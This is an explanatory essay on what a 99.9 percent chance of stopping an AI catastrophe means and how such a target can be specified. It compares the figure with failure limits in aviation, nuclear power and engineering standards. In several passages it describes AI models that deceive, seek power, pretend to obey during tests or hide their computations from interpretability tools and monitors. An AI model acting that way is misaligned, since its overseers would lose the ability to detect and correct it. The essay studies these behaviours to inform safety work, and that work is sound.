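# A 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe: what the target means and how to quantify it for AI safety methods

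## Where the 99.9 percent figure comes from

Developers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe with methods such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, monitoring it while it works and auditing it before release. Any such method, meant to prevent a catastrophe or stop it in time, is a safeguard. A reliability target is the minimum probability of success required of a safeguard or a set of safeguards.

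The target of a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe comes from a footnote in a May 2025 blog post by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models. Nanda was writing about the narrower question of whether researchers could reliably catch a deceptive AI by reading its internals. He was responding to an argument that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had made the month before.

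### Amodei's case for looking inside

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from code written line by line, so its developers cannot look up why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the attempt to find out. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei attributed many of the dangers of AI to this opacity. He argued that training might produce a model that deceives people and seeks power. Testing for deception by talking to the model, he argued, is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist: how they answer can be informative, but the method is unreliable.

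Amodei wants a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users trick a model into giving dangerous help. He has real but partial evidence that researchers could build one. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that match concepts a person can recognise, in a mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found about three percent at most. The researchers had also traced some "circuits", the chains of features that lead to a model's answer. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas activates and then triggers one for Austin.

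The exercise closest to the use Amodei has in mind was an audit in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one team succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools. So the tools can help find a planted fault, but a handful of teams working on one model is too small a sample to show how often the tools would miss one.

From this Amodei concluded that there is a realistic path to interpretability as "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI". He would bet strongly on the field getting there within five to ten years, and he said Anthropic's goal for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". But he feared that AI would advance faster, and thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

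Amodei never quantifies "reliable." A scan that caught the same 60 percent of problems every time would reliably detect most of them, but it would be too weak to rely on for preventing a catastrophe. He also doesn't claim that the scan would be enough by itself. He wants it to be an independent check on the training methods meant to make a model behave, and he warns developers against training on its results, because the scan is no longer a good test once a model has learned to satisfy it. He adds in a footnote that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk.

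### Nanda's answer

Nanda replied on 4 May in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), criticising a view he had once held. His first version criticised the stronger claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path to detecting deception. He reworded the introduction after reading Amodei more closely and finding that he had not explicitly said this. The remaining dispute is narrower and concerns whether interpretability is a realistic path to high reliability at all.

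Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor black-box methods will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without a substantial breakthrough. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs.

For interpretability, most of his reasons concern what researchers can miss. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, and the tools that separate the concepts make errors. Researchers also have no known correct interpretation to check theirs against. Models seem to contain a long tail of special cases and partly learned heuristics beyond the tidy structures that researchers publish. Perhaps the worst problem is proving a negative, because a researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have overlooked one. A capable enough model might also learn to arrange its computations so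 that researchers cannot read them with these tools.

As Amodei pointed out, a model may recognise a black-box test and pretend to obey until it ends. Nanda complains that people count this weakness against black-box methods but don't hold interpretability to the same standard.

Nanda's thesis rests partly on a general prior that high confidence in any complex property of a complex system, across situations nobody can predict, is rarely possible. He also admits that he is forecasting research, which he calls highly questionable, and that he cannot reason well about what huge numbers of automated researchers might discover. The thesis is about superintelligence. He expects imperfect methods, especially in combination, to add a good deal of safety for the powerful but less capable systems that would come before it.

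Nanda has since held to this position. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that interpretability will not guarantee that a model is not being deceptive, and that he does not think anything else will either. By December 2025 his team had also changed its work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which researchers can measure progress with proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on a case at Anthropic in which a simple way of steering a model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

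### The footnote

The thesis needs some definition of "high reliability." In the footnote, Nanda says he is unsure of the best precise definition and offers "maybe 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome?" He adds, "It's not key to my argument." That seems right, because he argues that nobody will be able to justify very high confidence, and his argument would be much the same with a figure of 99 or 99.99 percent.

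In a second footnote, he writes that "safety" is messy to define and uses it in the post to mean one of two things. Evaluations, done before release, check whether the model is thinking misaligned thoughts, that is, whether it has aims its developers did not intend. Monitoring, done while the model is in use, checks whether it is at that moment knowingly taking high-stakes actions against what people want.

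These two footnotes differ in scope. Both safety questions concern detecting a plot, which doesn't guarantee stopping it. A model that caused a disaster by honest mistake would pass both tests, and so might one that helped a malicious user. The phrase "a catastrophic outcome" covers all of these cases.

Readers commenting on the post applied the figure to other things, including the accuracy of a detector. One said that a deception detector made by the research organisation Apollo was 95 to 99 percent accurate. It used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Nanda evidently wrote the reply, since it refers to "my predictions". He said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar material and new generations of models. They might do so in a well-studied domain on a well-studied model, he wrote, "though 99.9% would still be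 impressive". Another reader used 99.9 percent for the share of a model that researchers understand, and suggested running only that share because a deception circuit might hide in the rest. Somebody answered that the chance of a superintelligence smuggling something harmful into the supposedly understood part was probably above 0.1 percent.

### Demands, failures and nines

Reliability engineering has terms for distinguishing these quantities, which a household smoke alarm can illustrate. The alarm is the safeguard. A demand is an occasion on which the catastrophe would happen unless a safeguard worked. Here, that is a fire at night that would kill the sleeping family if nothing woke them. Burnt toast is not a demand, even if it sets off the alarm. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the alarm fails to wake the family when such a fire breaks out.

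Residual risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains with the safeguard in place. Suppose the house has a 1 in 100 chance of such a fire in a given year, and the alarm fails in 1 fire out of 10. The residual risk is then 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000 a year. The family has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping that catastrophe in the year, even though its alarm is only 90 percent reliable. An alarm that was 99.9 percent reliable, with a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, would reduce the residual risk to 1 in 100,000 a year.

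Percentages this close to 100 are hard to compare by eye, so engineers often count the nines instead. Ninety percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. For a probability of success p, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

The expression in brackets is the probability of failure, and each additional nine divides it by ten. The number of nines can be fractional, as with 99.5 percent, which is 2.3 nines.

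| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Nines | Average number of demands until the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes that each demand is an independent trial with the same chance of failure.

Nines were already a common measure of service availability and material purity when the mathematician Terence Tao proposed them, in *Nines of safety* (2021), as a general unit for the chance of avoiding harm. He argued that the scale spaces out risks more sensibly than percentages do. Raising a success rate from 98 to 99 percent halves the failures and adds 0.3 nines, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds only 0.01. The unit also makes arithmetic easy, since an independent precaution adds its own nines to those already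 there.

Tao warns that a number of nines means nothing without the number of people exposed to the risk and the length of their exposure, and this applies directly to the footnote. If an activity has three nines of safety on any one day and the days are independent, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.999^365, about 69 percent, or roughly half a nine. If the days are not independent, safety can fall much less over the year. Tao's example is a workforce in which some people always perform a task correctly and the others always fail. A worker picked at random has the same chance of failing whether they do the task once or many times.

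Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought the measure into the study of existential risk from AI, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They argue that real systems cannot be totally reliable because of adversaries, rare events and dangers nobody has thought of. In many fields, people accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no achievable level is high enough for existential risks, because even one failure is permanent.

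They support this with a deliberately simple model in which existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate. The mean wait for the first is one divided by that rate. Each additional nine cuts the rate to a tenth, so civilisation lasts ten times as long on average. Going from three nines to four multiplies the expected lifetime by as much as going from two to three, so the model gives no reason to stop at 99.9 percent. A constant rate is a strong assumption for a technology that changes every few months, but the objection to a fixed stopping point does not depend on it.

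### What Nanda left open

A footnote doesn't have to specify the figure fully, but anyone who wants to use it needs a full specification. The first missing detail is what the probability applies to. A 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe each time protection is needed, in each year, or over the whole period in which dangerous AI exists are very different requirements. It matters just as much whether the figure applies to one safeguard or to all the protections against a disaster combined.

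Nanda gives no reason for choosing three nines (99.9 percent) over two or five. Tao, in a comment under his own post, remarks that most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1 percent chance of crashing, which is three nines of safety. By that standard the target looks lax for a catastrophe that could kill far more people than a plane crash, yet Nanda thinks no one can achieve it against a superintelligence.

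It is also unclear how anyone could show that a safeguard meets the target. A safeguard that is 99.9 percent reliable fails on average once in a thousand demands, and nobody intends to go through a thousand near-catastrophes to measure that rate. A short record is weak evidence because a safeguard that is only 99 percent reliable would still have about a 74 percent chance of getting through thirty independent demands without a failure, compared with 97 percent for one that meets the target.

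Nanda expects safeguards against superintelligence to miss the 99.9 percent target. He names three possible responses: not building superintelligence, relying on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or going ahead with imperfect safeguards. The target alone is not enough to decide among them.

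## What the percentage is a percentage of

A 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe could describe a monitor that misses one attack in a thousand, or a civilisation with one chance in a thousand of ending this century. The target has no fixed meaning until whoever sets it has stated five things:

- the event that the safeguard must prevent
- the condition, meaning whether the percentage applies once a demand has arisen or also covers the chance that one arises
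- the unit of exposure, such as a demand, a model or a year
- the time span
- whether the percentage is a frequency or a degree of belief

Nanda's footnote does not specify any of the five. The word "stopping" suggests that the percentage is conditional on a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, but one word is a weak basis for defining the target.

### The event

American state law sets some of the lowest thresholds for a catastrophe. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 to regulate developers of frontier models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have either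 given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The threshold applies to each incident separately. If a model ran a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each fraud would be far below the threshold.

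The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition but adds that a fall in share value is not property damage. Illinois has since adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes as virtually identical. These definitions all specify the event but leave open the other four parts of a target, including the probability and the period.

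AI companies have set higher thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a similar scale but counted only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. If a terrorist used a model to finish a weapon sooner, the resulting harm might meet California's definition but not Anthropic's.

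*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a still higher bar. It reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revised their ratings. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. An incident with 60 casualties counts as "substantial" on this scale, two levels below "catastrophic", but could be a catastrophe under California's definition.

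The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took additional precautions. A large enough financial loss also counts as catastrophic, so this is not a 10 percent chance of a million deaths. The study's thresholds for financial loss and deaths work out at $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million per death or serious injury in California's law, so the study's financial threshold is much easier to reach than its death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm, perhaps because money is easy to quantify, and that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

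Human extinction is the most severe outcome. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. This doesn't contradict the survey's much larger figures, which are for a different event and a different period.

Nobody has a good argument for any particular threshold short of extinction. An earlier draft of SB 53 considered by the California State Assembly set it at 100 people, not 50. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, complains that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for its numbers, and warns that a company could argue for a higher death toll threshold to put its system in a lower risk class. A company could do the same with a reliability target, since one that cannot promise 99.9 percent against incidents with 50 deaths may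 be able to promise it against incidents with a million. Thresholds also spread by convention. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper said he and his co-authors defined a major AI-enabled terrorist incident by 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, because some frontier AI laws use those thresholds.

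### Demand, failure and harm

The chance of a catastrophe is the product of three probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(demand) × P(safeguards fail | demand) × P(harm | demand and failure)

The vertical bar means "given". An overall target limits the whole product, while a conditional target limits only the middle factor, the probability of failure on demand.

If only true demands count, the last factor is 1, because every failure ends in catastrophe. But nobody can identify the true demands in advance. Developers can at best estimate the number of serious attempts. If "demand" covers all of those, the last factor is below 1, because some people who get past every safeguard will still fail when their chemistry goes wrong or the police catch them.

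Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone will seriously attempt to build a weapon with a model's help this year, and that there will be at most one such attempt. The safeguards fail against 2 percent of these attempts, and a quarter of the attempts that get through cause the catastrophe. The risk for the year is 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.001, so the chance of avoiding this catastrophe is 99.9 percent even though the safeguards stop only 98 percent of attempts.

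Now the company releases a more capable model behind the same safeguards. The chance of an attempt rises to 80 percent, and half of those who get through succeed. The risk becomes 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.008, which is eight times what the overall target allows, even though the safeguards are as reliable as before.

A good reason to prefer an overall target is that it limits what people actually fear. But two of the three factors depend on the outside world and are hard to estimate, so a company could claim to meet the target simply by assuming that attackers are rare and incompetent.

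Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly split risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but they use multiplication signs only to show that these factors interact, not to calculate a number. They also suggest dividing by the ability to cope with an accident, which they think may be zero once people have lost control of a powerful AI. If it is zero, the last factor in the formula above would be 1. For a superintelligence with its own aims, a cautious planner would set the first factor to 1 as well. The overall and conditional targets are then the same, and the safeguards alone have to meet the 99.9 percent target.

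A model can also cause a catastrophe by more than one route, and the risk from each is a separate product. Three routes with a risk of 0.1 percent each give a total risk of at most 0.3 percent, and less if some events belong to more than one route. In the Delphi study, an AI that helped to make a bioweapon would fit under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so adding up the 24 percentages would not give the total risk.

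### Repeated demands

A per-demand target says little about total risk until someone estimates the number of demands. Suppose that every failure is a catastrophe, and that a safeguard fails on each demand with a probability of 0.1 percent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n demands is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each demand has an independent 0.1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5 percent after 100 demands, 50 percent after 693, and 63 percent after 1,000. The first failure will therefore probably come sooner than the average wait of 1,000 demands.

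To hold the total risk to 0.1 percent over 1,000 demands, the failure probability p on each demand has to satisfy 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001. This makes p about one in a million, so each demand needs six nines of reliability instead of three. Every tenfold increase in the number of demands generally requires one more nine.

A company can therefore meet a per-demand target even as total risk grows with its model's use. To keep meeting a yearly target, it has to improve its safeguards as the number of demands rises.

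A per-model target doesn't limit the total risk from all models. Ten models that each carry an independent risk of 0.1 percent a year together carry a risk of about 1 percent a year. Kasirzadeh points out that a family of models may together exceed a catastrophic-risk threshold even though each model is below it. The total may also be more than the sum of the individual risks, because an attacker might combine several models that are each safe when tested alone, and no single model's percentage would include that risk.

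It's unclear what counts as one model. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a keyword search on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, turns up 15,000 models altered to remove their refusals. If a developer's target covers only the version it released, a catastrophe caused by an altered version wouldn't count against the target.

### One hidden defect

These totals all assume that failures are independent. At the opposite extreme, there is a 0.1 percent chance that the method never works, because of an overlooked flaw, and otherwise it works every time. The chance of failure on any one demand is still 0.1 percent, but so is the chance of at least one failure in a thousand demands, or in a million. Tao's workforce, in which some people always fail at a task and the rest never do, has the same structure.

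| Number of demands | Independent failures, 0.1% each | 0.1% chance of a total defect | 0.1% chance of a total defect, plus independent failures at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% | 63% |

Each percentage is the chance of at least one failure. In the last column, the possible defect accounts for most of the risk up to about 1,000 demands, and independent failures account for most of it after that.

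Over 1,000 demands, the expected number of failures is one whether the failures are independent or come from a possible total defect. Independent failures give a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, while the possible defect gives a 0.1 percent chance of 1,000 failures and a 99.9 percent chance of none. For disasters from which a society recovers, the two cases are equally bad on average, at least if nobody repairs the defect after the first disaster. Extinction can happen only once, so if any failure would cause it, the possible defect is much better because the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent.

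Copies of one model probably resemble the defect case more than the independent one, because they all have the same weights from the same training. If training gave the model a hidden aim, every copy has it, and if a monitor cannot recognise a certain kind of plot, it will miss that plot in every copy. Running a thousand copies is then closer to one trial than to a thousand independent trials.

Copies of a model don't always behave alike, because they receive different inputs and usually choose their words partly at random. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* lists a black-box method that relies on these differences: questioning many copies that cannot coordinate and looking for inconsistencies. A defect may also stay dormant until a rare input triggers it. If one demand in a thousand happens to contain the trigger, the chance of a failure after 1,000 demands is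 again 63 percent, even though every copy shares the defect. Attackers raise that chance by searching for the trigger and sharing it when they find it.

Developers also keep replacing their models. If each new generation has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a total defect, the chance of at least one such defect in twenty generations is about 2 percent. For this kind of failure, a target per model generation makes more sense than a target per demand.

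### The time span

A yearly risk y and a risk per century c convert into each other, if the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, by

y = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/100)

For small risks, dividing a limit per century by a hundred gives nearly the correct limit per year. A limit of 0.1 percent per century allows about 0.001 percent a year, or 1 in 100,000, which is five nines. A limit of 0.1 percent a year allows 9.5 percent over a century.

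The forecasters' 3 percent chance of extinction comes to about 0.04 percent a year if spread evenly over the roughly 75 years left in the century. A target of 99.9 percent a year would permit a 0.1 percent risk each year, more than twice what the forecasters already expected. A 99.9 percent target for preventing extinction is therefore demanding only if it covers a period much longer than a year.

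The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over time, though. Most of it might fall in the few years when AI systems first become able to overpower people. A yearly limit caps the risk in even the worst year, whereas a limit per century would let a society take the whole century's permitted risk in a single year.

A target that holds "for all time" can be met only if the risk keeps falling, because any constant yearly risk, however small, makes a catastrophe practically certain eventually. For example, a risk of 0.05 percent in the first decade that halved in every later decade would add up to 0.1 percent over all time.

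A target for preventing smaller catastrophes permanently is probably unachievable. "Something's eventually going to happen," Casper told the Harvard Gazette, referring to major AI-assisted incidents. He described the job of risk management as reducing their rate and making them more endurable. Reducing the rate calls for an annual target, while making incidents more endurable would lower the chance of harm after a failure.

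### Frequency or belief

A frequency is a share of cases. If a monitor stops 999 of 1,000 staged attacks, its success frequency in that test is 99.9 percent. A degree of belief is a person's confidence that something is true, and it can apply to an event that will happen at most once. A probability of human extinction has to be a degree of belief, because there is no series of extinctions to count.

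The Delphi percentages are beliefs too. Saeri and colleagues state that they are averages of the panel's judgments, not calibrated real-world frequencies. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval shows how precisely the study measured average opinion, so the real risk could be well outside it if the experts share a mistake.

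The difference affects how risk accumulates. A failure rate of 0.1 percent on independent demands is a frequency, so the chance of at least one failure grows with use. A 0.1 percent chance that the method never works is a degree of belief about a fact that is already settled, so further use does not increase it.

Real uncertainty is usually a mixture. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a monitor fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it fails on 1 in 100. Her probability of failure on the next demand is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.11 percent, close to the target. Over 1,000 independent demands, her probability of at least one failure is about 19 percent, compared with 63 percent for purely independent failures and 0.1 percent for a single defect, even though all three monitors have about the same chance of failing on the next demand.

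### A complete target

A well-formed target can fit into one sentence:

*[Safeguard] must have at least a 99.9 percent chance, as a [frequency or degree of belief], of preventing [event], [given a demand, or overall], for each [unit of exposure], during [time span].*

In the examples below, the catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, which is California's casualty threshold. The other details are invented.

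- **A monitor:** In the twelve months after release, the monitor must have a long-run success frequency of at least 99.9 percent per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which an AI agent's actions would cause the event unless the monitor led someone to stop them.
- **A pre-deployment audit:** For each model version that would cause the event at some point during its use, the company must be justified in believing, to a degree of at least 99.9 percent, that the audit will find the danger and prevent the release.
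- **A whole company's safeguards:** In each calendar year until 2030, an independent panel must believe, to a degree of at least 99.9 percent, that no model from the company will contribute materially to the event by any route, counting stolen and altered copies and allowing for the chance that no demand arises.

Meeting one of these targets does not mean meeting another. If ten independent demands arise in a year and the monitor is the only protection, a monitor that exactly meets its target leaves about a 1 percent risk, ten times the company's limit. The audit's target can be stricter than the company's. If the company releases one version a year and 5 percent of versions are dangerous, an audit that exactly meets its target leaves a 0.005 percent risk from that version, a twentieth of the company's limit.

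## Failure limits set by regulators and by AI developers

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on failure for decades. These limits cover different events and use different units of exposure, so they can't be compared directly, though many look much stricter than 99.9 percent.

### Aviation

In US aviation rules, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, such as the loss of all flight controls. The rules require each of these conditions to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

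An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to British regulators who were writing a safety standard for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of them. They reasoned that systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

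10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and the figure of 100 failure conditions is an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would carry three times the intended risk. The calculation also starts from the accident rate at the time rather than a judgment about how much risk passengers should bear. AI developers can't copy that step because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a starting rate.

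Even with a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, a large fleet flies enough hours for a catastrophe to be possible. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit then has about a 7 percent chance of occurring during the fleet's life. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be between seven and eight.

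The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because it considers aircraft's safety record in service acceptable. It warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low the failure's calculated probability.

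The FAA also accepts other methods where it thinks nobody can estimate a probability. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because evacuations can happen in too many different ways, and it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It doesn't think analysts can feasibly quantify the chance that a crew will make a mistake, but they may assume that the crew responds correctly if a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew. For complex systems that engineers can't test exhaustively, manufacturers may rely on a disciplined process for setting requirements and checking that the design meets them.

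These exceptions cover much of what AI developers do. Many AI safeguards rely on a person to read an alert and decide whether to act, and nobody can test a large model on every input. A developer who claimed 99.9 percent reliability for a monitor and its human reviewers together would be quantifying something that aviation regulators do not try to.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals on the risks that people already faced. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC history published in 2025, describes how the commission quantified this. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt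 death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

The 0.1 percent is a fraction of Americans' risk of dying in an accident, not the 0.1 percent chance of failure that a 99.9 percent target allows. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit for prompt death was about 5 in 10 million a year, or 6.3 nines.

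The commission chose the ratio by judgment rather than calculation. It judged 0.1 percent low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had argued for 1 percent.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. This standard allows adding at most 5 in 10 million to each person's yearly risk of death, so the yearly probability of extinction from AI would have to be no higher than that. A target of 99.9 percent a year allows a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times as high.

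Health risks are hard to calculate for an individual reactor, so engineers mostly use simpler measures. The best known is the frequency of severe damage to the reactor core, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. An advisory committee proposed this figure in 1980, partly because it thought that showing a much lower frequency with high confidence would be difficult once the analysis included sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The commission left the figure out of its 1986 policy on safety goals but endorsed it as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, describes it as a stand-in for the cancer goal. The stand-in for the prompt death goal is no more than one large early release of radioactive material in 100,000 years. Both benchmarks are somewhat stricter than the health goals require.

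Core damage usually becomes a public disaster only if the containment building also fails. For some new reactor designs, the commission accepted an objective that containment should fail in no more than one core melt in ten. Multiplying this by the core damage benchmark gives a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year:

10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year

The containment building, the last barrier between a melted core and the public, therefore needs only one nine of reliability (90 percent). Regulators can accept this because they expect cores to melt very rarely. If cores melted every year, a building that contained 90 percent of meltdowns would not be reliable enough.

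Another of the commission's numerical guidelines failed because the event it covered was not clearly defined. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but did not say what counted as large. NRC staff spent years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and asked to stop working on it.

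None of these numbers is a legal requirement. An NRC staff paper describes the policy as "not a regulation", although it influenced later decisions about which improvements to require. In 1990, the commission said estimates of reactor risk were still too uncertain for the goals to serve as licensing standards. An earlier version of the policy, from 1983, left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the commission saw no basis for measuring those risks.

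### 99.9 percent on demand

The international engineering standard IEC 61508 has a limit that corresponds directly to the conditional form of the 99.9 percent target. The standard covers electronic and programmable safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high, and sorts them into four safety integrity levels. For a system that is called on to act no more than once a year, the levels depend on the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand.

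| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

A reliability of 99.9 percent is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. By this standard it is demanding but not extraordinary.

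Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the accident. Suppose dangerous pressure builds up in a chemical reactor once every ten years, and every such event would cause an explosion if nothing intervened. The company decides that it can tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The shutdown system's failure probability must then be no more than

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/1,000

This plant needs a 99.9 percent reliable shutdown system. If the pressure built up only once in a thousand years, a 90 percent reliable system would be enough. The required reliability therefore depends on how frequent accidents can tolerably be and how often the system is needed.

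For systems that face demands more than once a year, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is then one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Over a year (8,760 hours), that is a failure probability of about 0.09 percent, or a little over 99.9 percent reliability. An AI monitor that faces attempted misuse every day belongs in the category with hourly limits.

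The standard doesn't treat a low failure rate as sufficient either. Each level also requires particular design and checking methods, because software mistakes, unlike parts that wear out, don't cause failures at a known rate.

### Nuclear weapons and Martian samples

Some rarer and graver events have stricter limits. In 1968, the US Department of Defense adopted the Walske criteria for accidental nuclear detonation. In normal storage and handling, the chance that a malfunction makes a warhead detonate must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or plane crash, the limit is one in a million per accident.

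The limit for accidents is a probability of failure on demand for an event that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. It requires 99.9999 percent reliability, a thousand times stricter than the 99.9 percent target. The lifetime limit applies to each warhead, so the risk adds up across the stockpile. If 10,000 warheads were all exactly at the limit, the chance of an accidental detonation in normal conditions would be about 1 in 100,000 over their lifetimes.

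A more speculative danger is that rock and soil brought back from Mars might contain organisms that could harm life on Earth. In 2012, a panel of the European Science Foundation recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre or more across below one in a million.

This limits the chance of a release, not of a catastrophe, which would also require the particle to contain something alive and dangerous. If the particle had a 1 percent chance of containing a living organism, and that organism had a 1 percent chance of doing serious damage, the chance of a catastrophe would be at most one in 10 billion. Planners have no evidence for either percentage, so they set the limit on release, which engineers can control. AI developers could likewise set a limit on the chance that a model's weights are stolen, without estimating what a thief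 would do with them.

### Which limits are comparable with 99.9 percent

The table lists each limit with the event it covers and its unit. The last column gives the form of the 99.9 percent target closest to that limit.

| Field | Event | Limit | Unit | Closest form of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion | Flight hour | Overall, one route, after converting the unit |
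| Aviation | All catastrophic system failures together | 1 in 10 million | Flight hour | Overall, after converting the unit |
| US nuclear power | Prompt death of a person living within a mile | About 1 in 2 million | Year | Overall, per year |
| US nuclear power | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year | Overall, per system and year |
| US nuclear power | Containment failure | 1 in 10 | Core melt | Per demand |
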